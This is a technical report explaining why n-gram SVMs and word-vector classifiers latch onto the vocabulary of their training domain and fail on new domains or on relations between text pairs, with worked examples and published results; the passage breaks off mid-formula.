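# Why text classifiers built on surface features learn the vocabulary of their training domain and fail in new ones

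## Text classifiers, domains and relations: the background

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, or to a pair of texts, after training on examples that people have labelled by hand. Spam filters work this way, and so do programs that sort hotel reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Many classifiers use only surface features, which are properties a program can read directly off the text without analysing its meaning, such as the presence of a word. These classifiers often do well on the kind of text they were trained on and considerably worse on other kinds.

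Suppose a team trains such a classifier on medical text to judge whether one statement supports another. The examples might come from *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024), a medical question-answering dataset with annotated arguments, in which support means any statement or observation that justifies another. An invented example is "the patient's temperature has been normal for three days" and "the infection has cleared". The classifier labels new medical pairs well. The team then gives it human-rights case law, where *Enhancing Legal Argument Mining with Domain Pre-training and Neural Networks* (2022) looked for the support that premises give a conclusion. A pair could now be "the applicant waited five years for a hearing" and "the length of the proceedings was unreasonable". A human reader easily sees the same relation in both pairs, but the classifier relies only on words, and the only words the pairs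 share are "the" and "for".

### From a sentence to a list of counts

A text classifier takes a list of numbers as input, and the simplest way to turn a text into one is to count its n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent words (or characters) that serves as one feature. Single words are unigrams and pairs of adjacent words are bigrams. The sentence "the drug reduced the pain" has the unigrams "the" (twice), "drug", "reduced" and "pain", and the bigrams "the drug", "drug reduced", "reduced the" and "the pain". The sentence's list of numbers, or vector, has one position for every n-gram in the training vocabulary. Eight positions hold a count, and the rest hold zero.

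In his influential 1998 paper, *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, Joachims counted only single words. He kept words that occurred at least three times in the training data, dropped stop words such as "and" and "or", gave rarer words more weight and scaled every document vector to the same length. The vectors still had about 10,000 dimensions or more.

Unigram counts discard word order, so "the pain reduced the drug" has the same unigram vector as the original sentence. Bigrams distinguish the two, because "drug reduced" and "pain reduced" are different features. But bigrams can't distinguish "the nurse called the doctor and the patient called the lawyer" from "the patient called the doctor and the nurse called the lawyer", because both contain the same bigrams the same number of times, even though the callers are swapped. The vectors also don't represent similarity in meaning.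 "Drug" and "medicine" occupy separate positions, no closer to each other than either is to "lawyer".

Joachims cited information retrieval research suggesting that word order matters little for many tasks. A reader can often guess an article's subject from a shuffled list of its words.

### Scoring a text

A linear classifier turns the vector into a decision with one formula:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the vector of counts, w is a list with one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. The dot is the scalar product, which multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results. The text gets one label if f(x) is above zero and the other if it is below.

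Suppose a classifier with unigram features scores the review "clean room but rude staff" using these made-up weights: +0.9 for "clean", 0 for "room", −0.2 for "but", −1.4 for "rude", +0.1 for "staff", and b = 0.3. The sum is −0.3, so the classifier labels the review negative. "Rude" contributes −1.4 to every review in which it occurs once, whatever the words around it. A bigram such as "not rude" can have its own weight that offsets this, but that weight is also fixed.

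A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier of this form, trained to find the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin. Researchers were already using many other methods to classify text when SVMs arrived. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998) lists regression, nearest-neighbour and Bayesian classifiers, decision trees, neural networks and rule learners, and mentions Joachims' SVMs as a promising new method.

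Joachims gave several reasons why SVMs should suit text. Their protection against overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data) depends on the width of the margin and need not depend on the number of features, so they can handle 10,000 features. Each document contains only a few of the words used as features. He also found that most text categories are linearly separable, which means that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. To show that very few words are irrelevant, he ranked the words in a collection of Reuters news stories by how informative they were about one category, then trained a simpler classifier on only the lowest-ranked ones. It still did much better than chance. He concluded that a good classifier should combine a great many features, each adding a little evidence. This is sound advice for sorting news, but it also means that a classifier may rest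 on thousands of small correlations that nobody has examined.

Joachims trained SVMs to assign disease categories to medical abstracts from 1991, using 10,000 abstracts for training and the next 10,000 for testing. The SVMs scored about 66 out of 100 on a measure that balances misses against false alarms, while the best of the older methods scored 59.1. These SVMs used kernels, which allow curved boundaries, though a linear rule could separate every category in this collection. SVMs also needed no feature selection and little tuning, so they became a standard choice. But the training and test abstracts came from the same collection and the same year, so the experiment did not test how well the learned weights would work on other text.

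### Domains and transfer

A domain is a source of text with its own topics, vocabulary and style, such as hotel reviews or medical abstracts. *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (Daumé and Marcu, 2006) treats each domain as a probability distribution from which texts and their labels come. Learning theory usually assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In practice, as the paper points out, their distributions are often related but not identical.

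They model each domain as a mixture of material specific to it and material common to both. They illustrate this with part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. "The" is a determiner everywhere, but "monitor" is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and most likely a noun in technical documentation. So the word "the" is a general cue, a feature that predicts the label in every domain considered, while "monitor" as a sign of a verb is a domain cue, which predicts the label only in the training domain. Because the rule about "monitor" is correct for the newspaper, more newspaper text would not reveal that it fails elsewhere.

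An in-domain test uses new examples from the training domain. A cross-domain test uses examples from a domain that had no labelled examples in the training set, and performance on it is called transfer. In *From Debates to Diplomacy*, Poiaganova and Stede (2025) describe the typical cross-domain test as training on legal text and evaluating on medical text, the reverse of the opening case.

Researchers define domains differently, however. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) treats controversies within education, such as homeschooling and single-sex schools, as separate domains. Poiaganova and Stede stayed within politics and changed the register, from US presidential debates to speeches in the UN Security Council. A cross-domain score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the domains are.

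Datasets from different domains can differ in their labels as well as their vocabulary. *CasiMedicos-Arg* marks support and attack between statements, while the classifier in *Enhancing Legal Argument Mining with Domain Pre-training and Neural Networks* had to predict whether two nearby clauses belong to the same argument. A classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other would face both new words and a somewhat different task, and either could cause a poor score.

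### Properties of one text and relations between two

Whether one statement supports another depends on both statements, whereas a hotel review is positive or negative on its own. *Decompositional Argument Mining* (Gemechu and Reed, 2019) gives an example from student essays. The statement that advertising cigarettes and alcohol will harm children supports the statement that such advertising should be banned, and attacks the statement that modern society needs advertising. The first statement is the same in both pairs but the label changes, so a classifier that weighs only that statement's words cannot label both pairs correctly.

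In this report, an "inference relation" is a relation between two words or statements in which one implies or supports the other. The main case between words is hypernymy, where one word names a broader category that includes the other, as "animal" does for "dog". Hypernymy has a direction, since every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog.

Textual entailment is the corresponding relation between whole statements. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set out the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it. "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian" because "civilian" is a broader word than "peasant". The second sentence does not entail the first.

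The standard for textual entailment is looser than in formal semantics, where the hypothesis must be true in every circumstance in which the text is true. In one PASCAL example, the text reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers labelled the pair as entailment, although they conceded that he could in theory have been wounded and died the next year. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) kept this standard, requiring only that a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

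Support between arguments is an even weaker relation, because a premise supports a conclusion if it gives a reason to believe it, even if that reason is not decisive. In a 2014 speech that Poiaganova and Stede annotated, the United Kingdom supported its claim that the situation in eastern Ukraine was deteriorating by pointing out that armed groups had stormed a prosecutor's office. One statement attacks another if it undermines or contradicts it. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) classifies each ordered pair of statements as support, attack or none, and treats the reverse order as a separate prediction.

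These relations are also hard to identify from the words alone because similar statements don't always support each other, and dissimilar ones sometimes do. Gemechu and Reed used an automatic similarity score to compare statements about family camping trips. One pair scored 0.737 but had no argument relation, while another scored only 0.45 even though one statement supported the other. Speakers also commonly leave out what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, as Habernal and Gurevych explain it, calls the *warrant*, which justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, Harry's birth in Bermuda supports the claim that he is a British subject because people born in Bermuda generally are. If a speaker doesn't state that warrant, no feature of the text records it.

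### Measuring success

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. It overstates how well a classifier performs when one label is much more common than another. The Security Council corpus has 2,623 support pairs and 350 attack pairs, so a program that always answered "support" would be right 88% of the time.

Researchers therefore measure each class separately. Precision (P) is the share of the classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the true members of the class that the classifier finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "support" gets an F1 of 0.94 for support and 0 for attack, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

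Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use for macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall across the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank the same classifiers differently.

The other trap, which directly affects cross-domain tests, is that macro F1 depends on how common each class is, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. In one of his examples, a classifier finds 15 of the 25 members of one class and 10 of the 15 members of another. If the second class doubles in size and the unchanged classifier finds the same proportion of it, macro F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.63. That shift is tiny, but with two classes, macro precision can shift by almost 0.5 for the same reason. Part of a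 fall in score between two domains may therefore come from a different mix of labels.

### What did the classifier learn?

A high score on new medical pairs shows that the classifier's weights respond to something that correlates with support in medical text. If they responded to the support relation itself, the classifier should also work on legal text. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) make the same point in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* about recognising arguments in single sentences. An argument has a form, such as "X should Y, because Z", that stays the same whether the subject is homework or plastic waste.

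They also measured how much vocabulary 17 English argument datasets have in common. For any two datasets, the words found in both made up only 7–36% of all the words found in either. For function words and discourse markers such as "because" and "therefore", the overlap was above 73%. A classifier whose weight sits on "because" would find most of its evidence again in a new dataset, and one whose weight sits on the names of diseases would not. (Deleting stop-words before training, as Joachims did, is sensible for sorting news by topic. It looks like a poor start for finding arguments.)

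Surface features other than vocabulary can also stand in for a relation. After collecting their entailment pairs, the PASCAL organisers noticed that "no" was the more common answer among pairs with very high word overlap. This was an unintended side effect of how the annotators chose examples, and several competing teams noticed it too. A program could score higher by answering "no" whenever two sentences looked nearly identical, but that rule has nothing to do with entailment and would hurt the program on data without the same accidental pattern.

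The problem persists beyond n-gram SVMs. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), an open competition, encourages entrants to build systems that do not rely on lexical shortcuts when applied to datasets they were not trained on. The question remains what the medical classifier learned from its training pairs, if not the relation between the statements.

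## How an n-gram support vector machine turns training vocabulary into a rule

A linear SVM gets its weights from the labelled training examples and nothing else, so the training calculation shows what the medical classifier could have learned. Each training example i has a vector of n-gram counts, xᵢ, and a label, yᵢ, which is +1 for one class (here "support") and −1 for the other. Training looks for the weights w and the constant b, usually called the bias, that make this quantity as small as possible:

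½ w·w + C Σ ξᵢ

Two conditions apply to every example:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The part in brackets is the example's score. Multiplying it by the label gives a positive number when the score has the right sign, so the condition requires every example to score at least 1 on its own side of zero. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which the example may fall short of 1. If ξᵢ is above 1, the example is on the wrong side of zero.

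The term w·w is the sum of the squared weights. The margin between the classes is 2/√(w·w) wide, so small weights mean a wide margin. The researcher chooses C, a positive number that sets how heavily training penalizes slack. Stanford's *Soft margin classification* explains that a large C adds a large penalty for any badly fitted example, while a small C allows a wider margin that fits a few odd documents badly. A hard-margin SVM allows no slack.

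The solution always has the same form:

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Training computes a number αᵢ between 0 and C for each example. Most examples usually lie beyond the margin and have an αᵢ of 0. Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* defines the support vectors as the examples with a non-zero αᵢ. The weight vector is a sum of these training texts, with the positive support vectors added and the negative ones subtracted.

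Some versions square the slack, which Wang and Manning (2012, *Baselines and Bigrams*) found more stable for text. Squaring removes the upper limit on αᵢ, but w is still a sum of training texts.

### N-grams that never occurred in training

For a single n-gram j, the formula becomes wⱼ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the count of that n-gram in example i. If the n-gram never occurs in training, every xᵢⱼ is 0, so its weight is exactly 0. This also follows from the objective, because a non-zero weight would increase w·w without helping any training example meet its condition.

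The weight a classifier gives an n-gram it never saw in training depends on the penalty for large weights. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) points out that plain least-squares fitting, which has no such penalty, leaves the weights of unseen features unspecified. In practice, unseen n-grams seldom get a weight at all, because most software builds its list of n-grams from the training texts and drops everything else before scoring. *N-gram-Based Low-Dimensional Representation for Document Classification* (Lebret and Collobert, 2014) lists this inability to handle unseen words among the drawbacks of classical models.

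So for a text from a new domain the score shrinks to

f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, summed only over n-grams that also occurred in training.

A word adds nothing to this sum if it is missing from either the training domain or the new one. Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a kitchen appliance that is "a breeze" to clean. The phrase is good evidence of a happy customer, but it is missing from the book reviews, so a classifier trained on those gives it no weight. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (Kouw, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2015) describes the opposite case. Training on book reviews correctly puts large positive weights on "interesting" and "insightful", but these words hardly ever appear in reviews of kitchen appliances, so the weights are almost useless there.

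The n-grams that remain can also cause errors. Kouw and colleagues mention that people may like "small" electronics and dislike "small" cars. A weight for "small" learned from electronics reviews would then shift the scores of car reviews in the wrong direction.

### An example with two training texts

With only two training texts, the whole calculation fits on a page. Suppose the positive text contains the words {smoking, cancer} and the negative text contains {smoking, football}. In each text, the classifier has pooled the words of two statements, and the positive label means that one statement supports the other.

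With the counts in the order smoking, cancer, football, the positive text is (1, 1, 0) and the negative text is (1, 0, 1). Call the three weights s, c and f. A hard-margin SVM then has to satisfy

s + c + b ≥ 1 and s + f + b ≤ −1.

Subtracting one condition from the other gives c − f ≥ 2. The sum of squares is smallest when this difference is exactly 2 and split evenly, so c = +1 and f = −1. "Smoking" adds the same amount to both texts and can't help to separate them, so its weight is 0. The two conditions now reduce to b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, so b = 0. With α = 1 for both texts, the formula for the solution gives the same weights, w = (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1).

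The text {perjury, conviction} scores 0, exactly on the boundary, because neither word occurred in training, so the classifier has no basis for either label. The text {telephones, cancer} scores +1, as high as the positive training text. It would score +1 whether the first statement supported the second, contradicted it, or was unrelated to it. The text {football, concussion} scores −1, although a statement about football can support one about concussion.

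A text made up entirely of unfamiliar words usually doesn't score 0, because the bias is rarely 0 in practice. Adding a second positive text, {smoking, emphysema}, and solving again gives "cancer" and "emphysema" weights of +2/3 each, "football" a weight of −4/3, and a bias of +1/3. The text {perjury, conviction} now scores +1/3 and is labeled "support", as is every other text with only unfamiliar words. On a legal dataset where most pairs really were support pairs, the classifier would appear to work.

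### What the choice of features changes

Longer n-grams are more specific, so bigrams such as "not rude" often help within a domain. Wang and Manning found that adding bigrams raised an SVM's accuracy on a large set of film reviews from 86.95% to 89.16%. Results were mixed for sorting newsgroup posts by topic, which they suggest is probably because certain topic keywords are indicative on their own. Adding trigrams slightly reduced performance.

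The drawback is that domains share less of this vocabulary. A bigram can recur in a new domain only if both its words appear there next to each other and in the same order. Lebret and Collobert counted the distinct n-grams in two collections of film reviews. The smaller, with 2,000 reviews, had 34,360 different words, 419,918 bigrams and 921,837 trigrams. The larger had about twice as many different words but more than six times as many trigrams (5,724,871). Even within film reviews, a larger collection would clearly have added many more new trigrams.

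Word bigrams alone can perform poorly even when the domain stays the same. *An Investigation of Supervised Learning Methods for Authorship Attribution* (2018) used SVMs to identify the authors of short texts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In one test, the classifier reached 91.5% accuracy with plain counts of single words and 69.3% with plain counts of word bigrams.

In the two-text example, adding the bigrams "smoking cancer" and "smoking football" splits the weight between each word and its bigram. "Cancer" and "smoking cancer" now get +½ each, and "football" and "smoking football" get −½ each. The score of the text {telephones, cancer} drops to +½ because it contains only one of the two positive features, but it is still positive for the wrong reason.

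Term weighting changes which words matter most. The common scheme, tf-idf, multiplies a word's count in a text by log(N/d), where N is the number of training texts and d is the number that contain the word. If 500 of 1,000 training texts contain "because" and 10 contain "carcinoma", the multipliers are 0.69 and 4.6, using natural logarithms. Each multiplier enters the score twice, once through the training texts that make up w and once through the new text. So for equal values of α, a support vector that shares "carcinoma" with the new text counts about 44 times as much as one that shares "because". This is partly offset because fewer training texts contain "carcinoma". But tf-idf still shifts weight towards rare words, which tend to be topical, and away from the connectives that Feger, Boland and Dietze found to be largely shared across argument datasets.

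The Hinglish results partly fit this account. Authors differ in how they use ordinary words, and switching from plain counts to tf-idf cut accuracy with single words from 91.5% to 78.9%. But with character trigrams, tf-idf raised accuracy from 91.9% to 93.3%. These tests all used one dataset, so they show that weighting matters but not how it affects transfer.

The regularisation constant C limits how much a single example can contribute to the weights. Since no αᵢ exceeds C, an n-gram's weight can't be larger than C times its total count in the training texts. With a small C, a word that occurs once can't get a large weight, but a word that occurs in hundreds of texts of one class can. With a large C, training can use a rare word to fit one hard-to-classify document. A smaller C therefore prevents some accidental large weights, but it can still allow one for a word like "patient", which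 is frequent in medical text and may not be useful in other domains. Changing C also can't give a weight to a word that never appears in the training texts. In the two-text example, setting C to 0.25 reduces the weights of "cancer" and "football" to +0.25 and −0.25. The score of {telephones, cancer} falls to +0.25, and its label stays the same.

Character n-grams reduce the number of unseen features, because words with different meanings often share short strings of letters. This helps with inflections and misspellings, and it lets a classifier trained on "smoking" give some weight to "smoker". But the overlap can also be a coincidence. An SVM trained on the two-text example with character trigrams within words gives +0.2 to each of the four trigrams in "cancer" and −0.2 to each of the six in "football", with a bias of +0.2. It scores the text {hearing, cancelled} at +0.8, because "cancelled"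 begins with the same five letters as "cancer".

| Text | Words | Words and bigrams | Character trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, cancer (training, positive) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| smoking, football (training, negative) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| perjury, conviction | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| telephones, cancer | +1 | +½ | +1 |
| football, concussion | −1 | −½ | −1 |
| hearing, cancelled | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |

Researchers have long used character n-grams to identify authors, hoping to capture style rather than subject. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment by Bischoff and colleagues in which a classifier using character trigrams fell from 100% accuracy to 44.6% when they swapped the training and test domains. Wang concludes that whether a feature is independent of topic depends on how researchers encode and score it and how they divide the data for the test,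 not on the feature alone.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling the examples from one source, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The training and test sets then have the same vocabulary and the same links between words and labels. If support pairs in a medical dataset tend to mention cancer, they do so in both sets, and a weight on "cancer" improves the test score as much as a weight that reflected the support relation would.

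In *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021) report results for an SVM with tf-idf features that classified sentences as arguing for a proposal, arguing against it or containing no argument. The data covered eight controversial topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. The SVM scored an F1 of 0.573 when trained on all eight topics, and an average of 0.517 when they held each topic out of training in turn and tested on it.

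That gap is modest, but it was wider for abortion. On abortion sentences, an SVM trained only on that topic scored 0.595, while one trained on the other seven topics scored 0.463. Training on the topic's own vocabulary gave better results with fewer than 3,000 sentences than training on other topics did with more than 15,000.

A non-random split between training and test data helps only if it separates their vocabulary. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) trained classifiers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and always tested them on hotels that were absent from training. This was more careful than a random split, but all 20 hotels were in Chicago, so the training and test reviews still shared a city, a type of business and a method of collecting fakes. Wang describes a similar leak in authorship research, where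 Sawatphol and colleagues found that a model using only content words did very well on a benchmark labelled "cross-topic".

A better design makes the domain cue mislead the classifier. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) trained linear SVMs to identify newspaper columnists. The training articles by one group of columnists covered one topic and those by a second group covered another, and for the test the groups swapped topics. A classifier that had learned the topic would then pick a columnist from the wrong group, whereas one that had failed to tell two similar styles apart would pick the wrong columnist from the right group, so the two kinds of error can be counted separately. Features built on parts of speech, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, were least susceptible to the change of topic. An ordinary random split would have hidden the problem, because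 the topic would have helped the classifier find the right columnist.

### Reading the weights of trained classifiers

A linear SVM has the advantage that anyone can inspect its weights. The sign of an n-gram's weight shows which class the n-gram counts towards, and the size shows how much influence it has if the features are on comparable scales, as *Viewpoint and Topic Modeling of Current Events* (2016) notes for features with values between 0 and 1.

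Reuver and colleagues listed the ten top features for each pair of classes. In the SVM trained on abortion alone, the words that marked a sentence as against abortion, rather than for it, were "babies", "abortion", "life", "conception", "simply", "risks", "abortions", "complications", "birth" and "kill". At least six of these name the subject under discussion. The words on the other side included "reproductive", "mother", "healthy" and "illegal". Neither list contains a connective such as "because" or "therefore". (The word "simply" appears in both lists, which shouldn't happen if each word has one weight for the pair of classes, so the lists need a little caution.)

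Training on all eight topics changed the lists, but they still didn't consist mainly of argumentative language. The words against a proposal included "morality" and "statutes", which could plausibly help with a new topic, but also "workshop" and "format". The words indicating a sentence with no argument included "robert" and "lifenews", the name of an anti-abortion website. Reuver and colleagues saw no apparent overlap between the features of this SVM and those of the abortion SVM. Some topical vocabulary is to be expected because stance depends on the topic more than support does, but this is a weaker justification for a word like "robert".

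Sensible-looking features can also be domain cues. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019) examined the top n-grams of classifiers trained on public comments about proposed government regulations. "Unintended consequences" and "adversely affect" indicated an argument, "please reject" indicated opposition, and "lawsuit" and "litigation" indicated a legal challenge. The paper treats these n-grams as evidence that the classifiers captured meaningful distinctions, which seems right for public comments. In court judgments, though, "litigation" would occur in all sorts of arguments, and "please reject" would rarely appear.

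The hotel reviews show most clearly how a general tendency can become a weight on a local word. The best SVM that Ott and colleagues trained used single words, bigrams and counts of psychological word categories, and it was 89.8% accurate. Three human judges were 53% to 62% accurate on a subset of the reviews. The SVM's 15 strongest signs of a fake included "chicago", "hotel", "hilton", "luxury", "vacation", "spa" and "my husband". Its signs of a genuine review included "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and several punctuation marks.

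The word "Chicago" is useless for classifying reviews of Boston hotels. Ott and colleagues connect "bathroom" with psychological research suggesting that liars have difficulty inventing spatial detail. If they are right, fake restaurant reviews should also contain less spatial detail than genuine ones, in which a customer might mention the draughty table beside the kitchen door. The SVM doesn't make this connection. It has a weight for "bathroom", but the weight for "draughty" is 0 if that word never occurred in the hotel reviews.

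## Why word features for a pair do not capture the relation between them

A linear SVM scores a pair of statements by adding up word weights, and no choice of weights lets that sum represent how the statements relate to each other.

The simplest pairs consist of two single words, with the label "yes" if the first entails the second, as "cat" entails "animal". From here on, x stands for the first member of a pair and y for the second. A linear classifier can have separate weights for the two positions, so that "animal" counts differently as a first word and as a second. Its score is then

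f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c

where a(x) is what the first word contributes, b(y) is what the second contributes, and c is a constant. The classifier answers "yes" when the score is above zero.

Suppose a classifier scores each pair (x, y) as a(x) + b(y) + c, accepts pairs with positive scores, and correctly accepts (cat, animal) and (chair, furniture). The two scores add up to a(cat) + b(animal) + a(chair) + b(furniture) + 2c. Swapping the second words gives (cat, furniture) and (chair, animal), whose scores have the same total because each word contributes the same amount as before. That total is positive, so at least one of the swapped pairs has a positive score, and the classifier accepts that a cat is furniture or that a chair is an animal. More training might change which mistake it makes, but any weights that accept both correct pairs will accept at least one wrong one.

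The proof works for any functions a and b, including sums of n-gram weights over whole statements. If the medical classifier labelled both of the opening examples correctly, it would also wrongly predict that a normal temperature supports the claim about slow court proceedings, or that a five-year wait for a hearing supports the claim that an infection has cleared. A classifier that pools the words of both statements also gives (animal, cat) the same score as (cat, animal), because a and b are then the same function.

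If the training data include both swapped pairs with the label "no", no weights can fit all four examples, because the correct pairs need a positive total and the wrong pairs need a negative one. In *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models*, Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020) compare this pattern to a chessboard and cite Minsky and Papert's 1969 result that linear methods can't learn it. They study how to predict how strongly drugs act on biological targets, and point out that an additive score would imply that a single drug is the best choice for every target.

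Additive models can still score well on a benchmark, because some drugs act strongly on many targets, just as some words are the second member of many correct pairs. Pahikkala, Numminen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Concordance Index*, proposed a measure that removes this advantage. It takes two drugs and two targets and checks whether a model correctly predicts which way of matching them gives the higher total effect. An additive model predicts the same total both ways, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

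### Classifiers trained on word vectors

The proof does not show how much this matters on real data. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, using classifiers with word vectors instead of n-grams. A word vector is a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, so training on "cat" provides some evidence about "dog" even if no training pair contains "dog". This largely solves the problem of unseen words, but a linear classifier's score is still additive.

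The experiments used nine sets of vectors built from Wikipedia, one for each combination of three kinds of context and three methods of turning contexts into numbers. The contexts were the five words on each side of the target word, the two words on each side marked with their positions, and the words grammatically linked to it. The methods were a large table of association scores, the same table compressed to 500 dimensions, and 500-dimensional vectors trained with word2vec, a program that learns to predict contexts. The classifiers were logistic regression (a linear method) and SVMs with linear or quadratic kernels. They took as input the two words' vectors joined end to end, the difference between the vectors, or only one of the two.

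Joining the two words' vectors was an established method. Turney and Mohammad (2014) stated the hypothesis behind it in *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, including the claim that "some conjunctions of contexts tend to indicate entailment". But a linear classifier on the joined vectors has no weight for the conjunction of a context of x and a context of y.

Levy and colleagues showed this from the SVM's own formula. The weights are a sum of training examples, so the score of a new pair depends on how it compares with each support vector. If (xₛ, yₛ) is a training pair, the comparison for joined vectors is

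x·xₛ + y·yₛ

The first product measures how similar the new pair's first word is to the training pair's first word, and the second does the same for the second words. If the classifier uses the difference y − x instead, the comparison also includes the terms −x·yₛ and −y·xₛ. Neither version contains x·y, the similarity between the two words of the new pair. Each term involves only one of those two words, so the score still has the form a(x) + b(y) + c.

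### Memorised words and ignored words

Lexical memorisation means learning that a particular word in one slot predicts the label, whatever word is in the other slot. If every training pair ending in "animal" is positive, a classifier can learn to accept any word before "animal". To test how well a classifier could do this way, Levy and colleagues trained classifiers whose only feature was the identity of y, the second word in the pair, then added the word vectors and compared the results.

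The experiments used five datasets. Kotlerman contains hand-labelled pairs of similar nouns. BLESS and Baroni contain hypernyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Turney covers many relations, including an object and its quality, such as "coat" and "warmth". The last, called Medical here, contains nouns from annotated medical propositions. The table gives F1 scores. Its last column adds the F1 of a program that always answers "yes", calculated from the class counts of each full dataset.

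| Dataset | Positive pairs | Random split: identity of y | Random split: with vectors added | Lexical split: best classifier | Lexical split: vector of y only | Lexical split: similarity of x and y | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 880 of 2,940 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 1,337 of 14,547 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
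| Baroni | 1,385 of 2,770 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 920 of 1,692 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Medical | 945 of 12,602 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

On BLESS, the identity of y, the second word in each pair, was enough for a score of 0.960, and the vectors added nothing. The dataset makes this easy because 1,185 of its hypernym pairs have only 129 different second words between them, as Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) found in *Hypernyms under Siege*.

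To rule out memorisation, Levy and colleagues divided the vocabulary into training words and test words, so that no word in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs. This lexical split meant discarding every pair that mixed the two, which was about half of each dataset. The best score on BLESS fell to 0.665, though the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. Even then, a classifier given only y's vector came within five points of the best classifier on four of the five datasets, which shows that the full classifiers were making little use of x.

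The last column weakens some of this evidence. On Kotlerman and Turney, always answering "yes" would score higher than the best trained classifier, if the test pairs had the same mix of labels as the full dataset. That classifier may therefore be no better than a constant answer, so we learn little from y alone doing nearly as well. We also learn little from simple similarity's score of 0.461 on Kotlerman, because a threshold low enough to accept every pair would give the same result. The evidence from BLESS and Medical is stronger, because the classifiers there scored far above the constant answer and still gained almost nothing from x.

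The most direct evidence came from mismatched pairs. Levy and colleagues took the positive test pairs, recombined their first and second words, and removed any combination that was itself a positive test pair. This produced pairs such as (banana, animal), nearly all of them presumably false. They called the share of these that a classifier accepted its match error, and compared it with recall, the share of true pairs it accepted. Across all classifiers and datasets, the relationship was close to

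match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs typically accepted about 75% of the mismatched ones. We should expect something like this from additive scores, because if no word occurs in more than one true pair, the average score of all the mismatched pairs equals the average score of the true pairs.

Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned whether y was a "prototypical hypernym", a word such as "animal" that often names a category, and to a lesser extent whether x looked like an instance of something. The contexts with the largest weights fit this explanation, and included "any" or "other" just before y and "such" or "including" just after it. In the medical data, one of the strongest contexts was "psychosomatic" just before y, which looks like a cue specific to that domain.

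They then tried two kernels that do include x·y. The first was the widely used Gaussian kernel, applied to the difference between the vectors. The second was their own:

(x·y × xₛ·yₛ)^(t/2) × (x·xₛ × y·yₛ)^((1−t)/2)

The parameter t sets the balance between similarity within each pair and similarity between the new pair and the training pair. With these kernels, match error fell to 0.618 × recall, or about 49% for a classifier that accepts 80% of the true pairs. F1 on Baroni rose from 0.769 with the better linear kernel to 0.859 with these. Similarity is especially useful on that dataset because its negative pairs are recombined positive ones. The gains on other datasets were small, and there was none on Turney. Similarity helps a classifier reject (banana, animal), but "cat" is also similar to "dog" without entailing it. And x·y is the same whichever word comes first, so it does not show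 which word entails the other.

### Features that join a word from each side

A more general way to include interactions is to create a feature for every combination of a word in x with a word in y, such as "flu" in the first statement and "fever" in the second. Apart from a constant, the score becomes

xᵀWy = Σ Wⱼₖ xⱼ yₖ

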